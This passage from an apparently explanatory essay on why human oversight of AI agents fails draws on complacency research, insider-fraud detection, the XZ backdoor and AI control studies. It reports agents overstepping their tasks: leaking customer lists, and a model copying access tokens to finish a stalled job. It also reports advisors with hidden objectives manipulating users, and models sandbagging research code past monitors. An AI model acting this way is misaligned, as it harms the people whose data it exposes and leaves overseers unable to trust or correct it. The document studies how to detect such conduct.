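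The difficulty remains when software raises the flags, because a person still has to investigate them. Network security analysts already do this work, and according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, they sift through large numbers of alerts, most of them false positives. If software with the same hit rate and false alarm rate had produced the 508 flags, only 1.6% of them would be real side actions. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets when targets were about that rare. A person who missed the same share while checking the flags would overlook two or three of the eight side actions that the software had found.

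## How does a good track record weaken checking?

The reviewer in that example at least examined every session. People who work with a reliable system often stop doing so, sometimes quickly. In the coding experiment described earlier, scrutiny seemed to fade after a single correct task. People in aviation worried about this *automation complacency* for years before anyone measured its effect on performance.

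### A simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) made that measurement in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants kept the aircraft on target by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

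For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught about 88% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine had become much worse at noticing its failures. They caught roughly a third of them, while people with the varying routine caught more than 80%.

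Some people in the constant group had a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which suggests that steady performance weakened checking even without a good record. Participants whose routine kept changing had a reason to keep checking.

When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all of the failures, whether the routine's performance was steady or not. In this experiment, then, steady performance led to complacency only when other work competed for people's attention. Overseers of agents usually have plenty of other work. The finance manager in the earlier example handed over the expense reconciliation in order to do something else.

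### One failure

Even the better routine in that experiment failed on about one in eight malfunctions, so participants had many chances to learn that it could fail. An agent that sends out a customer list, however, may never have done anything wrong before. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied a closer case in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, where the automation failed only once during a session.

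Only about half of the participants noticed the single failure when they also had to fly the simulation. Those who just had to monitor did much better. Participants were also more likely to miss the failure if it came near the end of the half-hour than near the beginning, as research on long watches would predict.

This is the closest laboratory match to a single side action, but it differs in two ways. The participants had an easier task in that they knew what a malfunction looked like and that catching one was part of their job, while a manager has no such description of the email. Their task was also harder, because a malfunction in the simulation soon passed, whereas a manager can still read a line in a log the next morning.

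### Complacency and bias as products of attention

*Automation bias* is a related problem in which people who use an automated aid to make decisions rely on its advice instead of the evidence they would otherwise have checked. This can lead to an *omission error*, in which someone fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, or a *commission error*, in which someone follows wrong advice even though better evidence is available.

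Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured omission and commission errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using students who monitored a simulated flight. When the automated aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded to the event about 59% of the time. Students who had only the instruments responded to the same events about 97% of the time. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when the instruments contradicted it. A manager who reads a clean closing summary without opening the log could easily make an omission error by missing a problem that the summary leaves out.

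Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks gives most attention to the ones that seem to need it, and a reliable system seems to need the least. With a decision aid, the person may look up less evidence before agreeing, or look at the evidence without properly taking it in, much like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and didn't notice it.

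Their model also includes a feedback loop. When a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one feels safer. Noticing a failure restores some caution. This correction is weak for side actions, because if an agent sends an email that nobody notices, skipping the next check feels as safe as it would after a harmless run.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They say automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A second reviewer who knows the first has already looked, or who trusts the same aid, may add less than a manager expects.

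Some training does help a little, so "cannot be prevented" is a strong phrase. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience rare failures of an aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not thoroughly enough. Letting people see a system fail seems to work better than telling them that it can.

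Expertise can even be a disadvantage. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small group, and the readers who score highest in one condition will tend to score lower in another by chance alone, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't establish a general pattern.

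In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test. Expertise may therefore help people who take the time to use it, though an employer who counts only finished tasks would see them as slower.

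### Losing track of the work

Complacency affects how often people look. Automation can also make it harder for them to understand what they see when they do look, because they have not been following the work.

Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine runs it properly. That person must handle whatever the designers could not automate, including rare emergencies, but gets little practice running the process. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

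Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, ranging from no help to full automation. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that these people had watched a machine work through the problem instead of doing it themselves, which left them with the facts but a poorer grasp of what they meant.

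A manager who reconciles the accounts by hand knows that the job requires the ledger, the card statements and a folder of receipts, and would find it strange to open the customer database. After a year of receiving finished ledgers from an agent, the same manager may no longer have a clear idea of which files the job requires, and may not find it odd when a log shows that the agent opened the database. This is an inference from Endsley and Kiris, who measured how people took over after a failure, not whether they noticed one.

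In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) analyzed 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people's routine performance improved and their workload tended to fall. However, they did worse when the automation failed, and they understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely once automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to choose the action. AI agents are well past that point, since they both choose actions and carry them out.

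The trade-off may be weaker among professionals in their own workplace. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report finding no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale power plant simulator. Licensed operators train constantly for failures and work in teams with fixed procedures. Few people who supervise an office agent have anything comparable, so the older laboratory findings may apply better to them than to control room operators.

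### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and the automated system, and to take over when necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. It warned the operator only a fraction of a second before the collision. The operator had been looking down towards her mobile phone and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the investigators, she could probably have avoided the crash or lessened its force if she had been watching the road.

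The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for failing to assess safety risks adequately, supervise its operators effectively or take measures against automation complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

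The operator had driven the same route dozens of times, and the case shows how a long series of uneventful trips can fail to prepare someone for an emergency. But it is poor evidence of how much complacency contributed to the failure, since looking at a phone also broke the company's rules and some drivers do it in ordinary cars. Herzberg was also in plain view of anyone who looked, unlike most side actions.

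Uber was like a firm that assigns someone to watch an agent and assumes that the person will do it. Managers could have seen from the car's recordings that its safety driver wasn't watching.

### Is it wrong to check a reliable system less?

Checking takes time, so a sensible person checks a system less often if it seldom fails. In *Attention and complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) build on this point to argue that many experiments said to demonstrate complacency do not. People with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, so their best strategy is to check each one as often as its failure rate and the seriousness of a failure justify. Someone who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss a failure that starts and ends between two checks, so a miss does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would have checked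 and show that real people checked less.

By this standard, the low detection rates in the flight simulation are ambiguous. Participants had three tasks, and neglecting the gauges to focus on the other two may have been a good choice.

Bahner and colleagues' experiment, mentioned above, comes closer to meeting the standard. Its 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults, and could look up all the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. They looked up too few, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. The experiment does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because the researchers counted the readings a person would need to be sure of a diagnosis, and being sure may not be worth the time.

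Whether a check is worth the time depends on the chance of harm, the size of the loss and the chance that the check prevents it. Suppose that each run of the expense agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a side action that costs the firm $5,000, and that a check has a 50% chance of catching it in time. The check is then worth

0.001 × $5,000 × 0.5 = $2.50.

If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, any check that takes longer than two and a half minutes costs more than it saves. It is therefore reasonable for a manager to glance at the result and move on, and for a firm to examine only a sample of runs.

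If the true chance is ten times higher, or 1 in 100, the same check is worth $25 and justifies 25 minutes of the manager's time. The argument for checking less therefore depends on how accurately the manager estimates the risk, and that estimate usually comes from the agent's record.

Comparing the ledger with the receipts, which cannot reveal the email, is worth nothing for this purpose at any level of risk.

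### What a correct ledger reveals about the risk

The engine-gauge routine's past performance was a fair guide to its future performance, because participants were watching for the same kind of failure each time. An agent, however, has at least two failure rates, one for mistakes in the assigned task and one for side actions. Two hundred correct ledgers are good evidence that the agent rarely makes mistakes in the task, but they may be no evidence of how often it takes side actions.

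A correct ledger should reassure the manager only to the extent that it is more likely after a harmless run than after a run with a side action. If the agent balances the ledger in 95% of both kinds of run, a balanced ledger multiplies the odds of a side action by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so even 200 balanced ledgers leave the odds unchanged.

What could lower them is a record of runs in which the manager would have noticed a side action and saw none. Imagine a manager who thinks it equally likely that the agent is of a safer type, which takes a harmful side action in 1 run in 1,000, or a riskier type, which does so in 1 run in 100. The average chance is 0.55% per run, and a check of the kind described above is worth $13.75. The manager then sees no side action in 200 runs. How reassuring this is depends on how many side actions the manager would have noticed:

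| Share of side actions the manager would have noticed | Average chance of a side action per run, after 200 runs with none seen | Value of the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23% | $5.66 |
| 15% | 0.49% | $12.24 |
| 0% | 0.55% | $13.75 |

The 15% comes from the illustrative detection chain at the beginning. A manager who would notice few side actions but treats the clean record as complete will value the next check at $5.66, less than half its worth. If this leads to fewer checks, the next 200 runs will be even less informative, although they will look just as clean.

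Completing the assigned task can even be slight evidence that an agent overstepped, because some agents overstep in order to finish, like the model that copied access tokens to restart a stalled job. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and completes 90% of those runs and 80% of the others. The chance that it overstepped in a completed run is then about 1.1 in 1,000.

An agent that understands instructions well may also be better at inferring what the user would not want, so a manager might reasonably trust it a little more. But this is a claim about how agents differ from one another, and testing it would require looking for side actions rather than counting correct ledgers.

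Moray and Inagaki are right that checking less is not a fault in itself, but their argument holds only if overseers have a realistic estimate of the failure rate. Ordinary experience of working with an agent does not give them that estimate for side actions.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Reliance on a capable agent can also affect decisions that people believe they have made themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advice service that a fictional farming cooperative subsidised for its members. They had to estimate the service's effect and recommend either extending it to all farms or closing it down.

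The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all members or only the farms enrolled in the service
- whether to weight farms by their production or count them equally

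A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know this. The agent's instructions were to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

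Some of this may have been reasonable, since an analyst with no preference loses little by accepting a sensible suggestion when a choice could go either way. But people who had already taken a side also changed their minds in 60% of the cases in which the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

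The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But by then the earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. The agent's four assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

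Afterwards, participants mostly reported their decisions correctly, and just over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that none of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's positions.

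An analyst who doesn't mention the agent may still be aware of it. When asked to justify a statistical method, an analyst will naturally give statistical reasons, wherever they came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore leave open whether the agent persuaded people or they went along with it. Either way, someone who has to rely on the analyst's explanation can't tell from it how the decision was made.

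People described their own decisions in similar ways before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices shown to experienced estate agents and to students. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as they swayed the students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

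The analysts had good reason to value the agent's help. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The report also states that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, though a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

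The trial adds to the older research because its agent was good at the part of the job that has right and wrong answers, and the analysts also followed it on the part that has none. The trial did not vary the agent's reliability, so it cannot show that good work on the first part caused the deference on the second. Participants may have deferred because the task was fictional, or because they knew statistics but were new to farming. Almost a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

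The timing of the agent's advice probably contributed. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

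The trial included no side action of the kind that the finance manager has to catch. The agent falsified nothing, and either option would have passed a competent review. As Turner points out, an analysis can look sound while resting on choices its author barely considered. A signature on such an analysis is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it appears to be.

How helpful advice feels is a poor guide to its quality. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. In the financial decisions, these advisors shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of their users still called them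 helpful.

Agents favor some options even when no one assigns them a position. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent on the farming task with no assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If an analyst reviews a colleague's work and both used that agent, they may agree because it gave them the same advice.

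## How long do human insiders go unnoticed, and who finds them?

Long before AI agents, employers had to oversee people who did good work while also doing something else. One US accounting firm was so pleased with an accountant that it gave her sole charge of two clients' books. One client was a staffing agency that her supervisor owned. The accountant added a fake employee to the agency's payroll and collected that employee's pay for six years. Her supervisor found out only while preparing to buy a house, when she saw that a large amount of cash was missing from one of the agency's accounts.

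An *insider* is someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems or data. An insider who steals while doing the job properly is the closest human equivalent of an agent that takes a side action. *Insider Threat Study* (2012), by Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues at CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes such thefts among 80 frauds, most of them against financial organisations. In 67 of the cases the thief was an insider. The comparison fits concealed side actions best, because these insiders knew they were doing wrong and usually covered it up.

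### A year before discovery

The largest collection of such cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners in 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third ended within six months, and 5% went on for more than five years.

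Fraudulent expense claims went on for a median of 18 months, longer than any other type of fraud except falsified financial statements. They cost relatively little, about $1,900 a month, which may be why no one investigated them sooner.

Frauds by senior people lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Cummings and colleagues found a similar gap between managers (33 months on average) and other staff (18 months). Frauds by the six accountants in their sample lasted longest, at 41 months. They write that many of the victims "tended to blindly trust" a lead accountant or branch manager. Trust is probably only part of the explanation, because senior people can also override checks and are harder for a junior colleague to question.

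The two studies differ on how long frauds last and on how much audits find, but agree that software finds very little:

| | ACFE | Cummings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 12 months (median) | about 32 months (average) |
| Tips, complaints and suspicions | 43% | 39% |
| Audit | 15% (internal audit) | 41% |
| Management review | 13% | no separate figure |
| Monitoring software | 3% | 6% |

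A few very long frauds can pull an average far above the median, so the first row exaggerates the difference. Cummings and colleagues also took their cases from the files of the US Secret Service, which investigates serious financial crime, and nearly all had ended in a conviction. The files don't record how 45% of the cases were detected, so the percentages are calculated from about 44 frauds, and the 6% for software is two or three cases.

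Most people who noticed something had no formal duty to look for it. In ACFE's data, 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. In the bank cases, employees detected 54% of the frauds and customers 30%, and none of those employees worked in IT. Slightly more of the frauds in ACFE's data came to light by accident than through automated monitoring.

A tip exposes fraud only if someone acts on it. One temporary bank worker stole 12 deposit bags containing more than $92,000 over three months. All 12 customers complained that their money had not reached their accounts, but the bank investigated only after the twelfth complaint. In ACFE's data, organisations with a formal channel for reports, such as a hotline or web form, detected frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Organisations with such channels may also be better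 run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

### The frauds nobody counts

It would be easy to read the 43% as the chance that a tip exposes a fraud, but it is the share of *discovered* frauds that came to light through tips. The hit rate is

D / (D + U),

where D is the number of frauds that someone discovered and U the number that nobody did. ACFE's report supplies a D of 2,402 but cannot supply U. If there were no undiscovered frauds, the hit rate would be 100%. If there were another 2,402, it would be 50%, and if there were 21,618, it would be 10%. Every figure in the report would be the same in all three cases. ACFE acknowledges that the true extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable".

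The time to detection has the same limitation. If more than half of all frauds go undetected, the typical fraud is never discovered, and the 12 months describes only the minority that are found. Very short frauds are probably missing too, because a manager who spots a false claim on the day it arrives is unlikely to call in a fraud examiner.

This also makes it hard to judge detection methods. Cummings and colleagues suggest that software may have stopped other frauds before they did any damage, and those cases would never have reached the Secret Service. Frauds that ACFE's members found through automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips. Either the software is faster, or it finds the kinds of fraud that are easier to find early.

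Even the best-known warning signs have no known false alarm rate. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one "behavioral red flag", but this figure covers only people the examiners already knew were guilty, not honest employees who show the same signs.

### Planted insiders

To measure what share of insiders get caught, researchers have to know about every insider in their data, including the ones who are missed. They can do this by planting the insiders.

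Maloof and Stephens (2007) tested their detection software, Elicit, on a real corporate network. Elicit recorded how employees searched for, read, downloaded and printed documents, and compared each person's activity with their past behaviour, their job and their colleagues' activity. It combined the results of 76 such checks into a daily threat score between 0 and 1, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.5. A separate team acted out scenarios based on real spies and thieves, such as an employee who gathers aviation documents unrelated to their work. Elicit's developers did not know the scenarios in advance.

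The results cover six performances, with a total of 19 days of planted activity. Elicit flagged the insider on 16 of those days, a hit rate of 84%. On an average working day, it also flagged 23 of the 1,548 people it scored, a false alarm rate of about 1.5%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2, far higher than that of the people in the approval experiments described earlier.

Because insiders are rare, most flags are still false. Over the roughly 45 working days in the two test months, an analyst would have faced about 1,000 false flags and 16 real ones. However, Elicit also ranked people by score, and the planted insider came first on 12 days and second on three. An analyst who checked only the top two names each day would have reviewed about 90 names and found the insider on 15 of the 16 days.

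Elicit completely missed one insider, who took software from an internal store, because none of the 76 checks covered that server. Maloof and Stephens left two other performances out of the results because a wrong network setting had kept the activity from reaching their sensors, a failure at the first step of the detection chain. If those two count as misses, Elicit caught five of eight insiders.

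Administrative staff made up 10% of the users but accounted for 39% of the false alarms, because their ordinary work involved many documents from many departments. An AI agent that handles paperwork for a whole office might look suspicious for the same reason.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) later funded a larger test, using records from about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the first two months. Monitoring software on the employees' computers recorded about 1,000 actions per person per day. A team led by CERT added invented misconduct to the records of a few real employees, and the researchers learned which employees only after submitting their results. The invented activity affected about 0.2% of the employees and 0.08% of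 the *user-days* (one person's activity on one day).

The researchers tried many ways of ranking user-days by how suspicious they looked. Two of them show how much depends on the way one measures success. In September 2012 there were 98 planted user-days to find:

| Method | AUC | Planted days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search for unusual behaviour | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
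| Search for the leader of a group stealing company secrets | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. By this measure the general method is clearly better. But an analyst with time to examine 500 user-days would have found 3 planted ones with the general method and 43 with the narrow one. The narrow method did well because the planted insiders that month were mostly groups of three conspiring to steal company secrets and start a rival firm. Like the code reviewers whom Braz and colleagues told to look for security faults, it benefited from a good guess about what to look for. Even so, it missed about half of the planted days in its top 5,000.

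*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, reports on 16 months of the same project, with 54 planted cases. A combination of several methods reached an average AUC of 0.87 on the individual cases they compared. At that score, in a month with 150,000 user-days, nearly 20,000 ordinary days would rank above a planted one on average. The researchers did much better at finding a first clue. In October 2012, when there were two groups of conspirators, an analyst reading down the best method's list would have reached the first planted day of one group at number 13 and of the other at number 17. Each group had several members who were active on several days, so finding one of those days could lead to the rest.

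These tests measure the hit rate for the planted cases, but their false alarm rate assumes that none of the real employees were misbehaving. Goldberg and colleagues point out that they could not measure the true false alarm rate, because nobody knew whether that was so. If the software had flagged a real thief, it would have counted as a false alarm. *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* (Caputo, Maloof and Stephens, 2009) describes a double-blind study with a cleaner comparison, between people playing malicious insiders and a harmless group.

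Real thieves among the staff would hardly change the false alarm rate, since there are probably few of them. A more serious problem is that the planted insiders may not resemble the ones who escape notice, because the scenarios came largely from known cases, in which the insider had been caught.

The published hit rates also measure software alone, and leave out whatever an analyst working through the flags would have missed.

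### Remote workers under false names

North Korea has placed IT specialists in remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a warning published in October, puts their number in the thousands and says they help fund the country's nuclear weapons programme. Some have also extorted their employers, but the scheme also benefits from their salaries, so they have good reason to do the job they were hired for. A manager who reviews only their code may find nothing wrong with it.

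Many of the public cases came to light through the laptops that employers send to new remote workers. The workers rely on people in the United States to receive the laptops and keep them running in their homes. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes two men who ran such "laptop farms". Their scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 US companies and brought in more than $5 million.

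*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors also charged two men with helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. One such search can expose workers at several companies, including companies that were happy with the work.

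Employers sometimes find the insider themselves. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise cyberattacks, described how it had hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. Its security software raised an alarm when the new engineer's laptop began loading malware, and the company cut off the laptop's access the same evening. The software had detected activity that wasn't part of the job the interviews had tested for.

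The FBI warns that no single indicator reliably identifies these workers, and recommends several layers of checks throughout a person's employment. As with fraud, nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. By May 2026, the Justice Department had secured eight sentences in five months against Americans who hosted the laptops. Fortune (2025) puts the total taken by such schemes at up to $600 million a year. If that is roughly right, the two cases above account for a very small part of it.

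### Half a second

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful improvements. Within about a year and a half, Jia Tan had become one of its maintainers, with the authority to publish new versions. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a hidden *backdoor*, code that could give an attacker control of a server through its remote login service.

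Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the XZ Utils backdoor, though he had no role in the project. He was measuring the database's speed, which required a machine with little else running, and noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered some odd error messages from a few weeks earlier. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected version came out. By then the backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, and few ordinary servers had it.

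Freund was looking for small differences in processor time, and the backdoor happened to cause one. This fits Simons and Chabris's finding that people more readily notice an unexpected thing when it resembles what they are attending to. Someone reviewing the program's new features, or checking that it still compressed files correctly, would have been much less likely to notice the backdoor.

Freund began investigating because of a symptom that few people would have measured and fewer would have pursued. He said the discovery had required a lot of coincidences. The case is often described as a success for open-source software, where anyone can inspect the code, but inspection helped Freund trace the cause only after he had noticed the symptom. One lucky catch can't show how often similar attempts fail, because an attempt with no such symptom might still be undiscovered.

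### Which of these clues would an agent leave?

Tips from employees exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds in ACFE's data (55% of the 43% detected through tips). Many such tips depend on working alongside someone. A colleague may overhear a phone call, or wonder why one person never lets anyone else handle an account. An agent that works alone in a terminal has few colleagues who could notice such things. Customers and vendors could still complain, since they notice what happens to them whether a person or an agent caused it. If the agent in the expense example emailed out the customer list, the first sign might be a customer asking why a stranger had their details.

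Overseers of AI agents would lose the clues that come from a person's private life. Cummings and colleagues recommend that employers look for unexplained financial gain when they repeat background checks. The accountant who invented an employee had credit card debts, which someone might have noticed. An agent has no personal finances to check, and it may have taken the side action simply to finish the job.

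Fear of being caught can also expose people. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded work on messages that might prompt spies to give themselves away. For example, an employer could hint that certain file searches may attract attention. An employee with a legitimate reason to search would probably ignore the hint, while a spy might stop searching, and that change would be noticeable. An AI agent that sees nothing wrong with its side action would have no reason to react.

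Human insiders also tend to give overseers many chances. Among the bank frauds that lasted 32 months or longer, the average number of thefts was 58, leaving out one extreme case with 756. In a simple model where every theft is equally likely to expose the thief, an average of 58 thefts before discovery implies a chance of about 1.7% per theft. If each theft has a chance *q* of exposing the thief, the chance of discovery within *n* thefts is

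1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With *q* at 1.7%, this gives about a 19% chance of detection over 12 thefts and 63% over 58. The estimate is crude because it comes from the slowest half of the discovered cases, but it shows why a year to detection is a poor guide to how well people catch a single act. An agent that sends out a customer list once gives its overseer one chance to catch it, while an agent that does so on every run may give 58 chances in an afternoon, with the damage building up just as quickly.

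In other ways an agent is easier to investigate than a person. Maloof and Stephens could directly link only 14.7% of the 91 million events on their network to a particular user, and 28.6% remained unattributed even after much further work. An agent's log can list every command in order, with the instruction that began the run. This advantage is smaller if the agent works through its user's own accounts, because the mail server may then record only that the user sent an email. Privacy is also less of an obstacle. Privacy concerns kept Maloof and Stephens from collecting traffic to and from the internet. An agent has no private correspondence, although its logs may contain other people's.

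An employer can also repeat an agent's run, which is impossible with an accountant's six years at a firm. Suppose the manager gives the same expense job to the agent 300 times in a copy of the office system. If the agent takes a side action in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If it does so in 0.1% of runs, the manager needs about 3,000 repeats for the same chance. The calculation holds only if the agent behaves in the copy as it does in the real office, and if someone or something checks more in each run than whether the ledger balances.

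When the staffing agency's owner caught her accountant, other employers learned almost nothing about their own accountants. But thousands of firms may use the same AI model, so a side action by an agent at one firm is evidence about the agents at all the others.

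## Do people find a hidden act when they know one may be there?

Managers who learn that the AI model behind their agent has leaked another company's customer list have good reason to start checking for such leaks. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had no such warning. A warning would solve the problem if inattention were the only cause.

*AI control* is a field that studies how to use an AI model safely even if it might be working against its users. Researchers assume that it is, and test whether the checks around it would still prevent serious harm. Early studies mostly assumed that human reviewers could examine only a small part of a model's work but would recognise a harmful action if they saw it. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, for example, reported that AI monitors had missed deliberately poor research work, but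 predicted that humans would notice it. Newer experiments provide evidence on how dependable reviewers are when they are suspicious.

### Altered research code

In a 2026 study, people had AI help and about two hours to audit machine-learning research code for deliberate alterations. They scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their first guess located the problem 38% of the time. The best AI model scored 0.77, and its first guess was right 42% of the time.

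The scale is the same AUC measure that researchers used to test software for catching insiders. Suppose an auditor examines four projects and rates the chance that someone has altered each one. The two altered projects get ratings of 80% and 40%, and the two clean ones get 60% and 10%. The altered project has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairings of an altered project with a clean one, so the auditor scores 0.75.

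In the simplest version of signal detection theory, a score of 0.68 corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.66. An auditor with that sensitivity who wrongly flags 5% of clean projects would catch about 16% of the altered ones. To catch 80%, the auditor would have to flag 57% of the clean projects. The best model would catch 27% of altered projects at the 5% false alarm rate, and would have to flag 42% of clean projects to catch 80% of the altered ones.

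The 38% is much better than chance, because a research project has many places where someone could make a change. But a team that fixed only the auditor's first suspect would usually leave the real fault in place.

### Knowing that a fault exists

More time might have helped these auditors, but some people fail to recognise a fault even in a short piece of code. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), developers reviewed code, then reviewed it again after a warning that it contained a vulnerability. The 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, read about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The code used whatever a person typed in without checking it. In one version, this let an attacker insert a database command, a weakness that textbooks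 describe. In the other, a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

The warning didn't specify the type of vulnerability, and 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never found it. Some of them may have skipped the second look because they wrongly thought they had already found it.

Participants were much better at finding the textbook weakness than the negative number, although the same mistake caused both and similar fixes would have removed them. Everyone had been warned that there was something to find, but the warning helped most when the fault looked like one they had learned to recognise.

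### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

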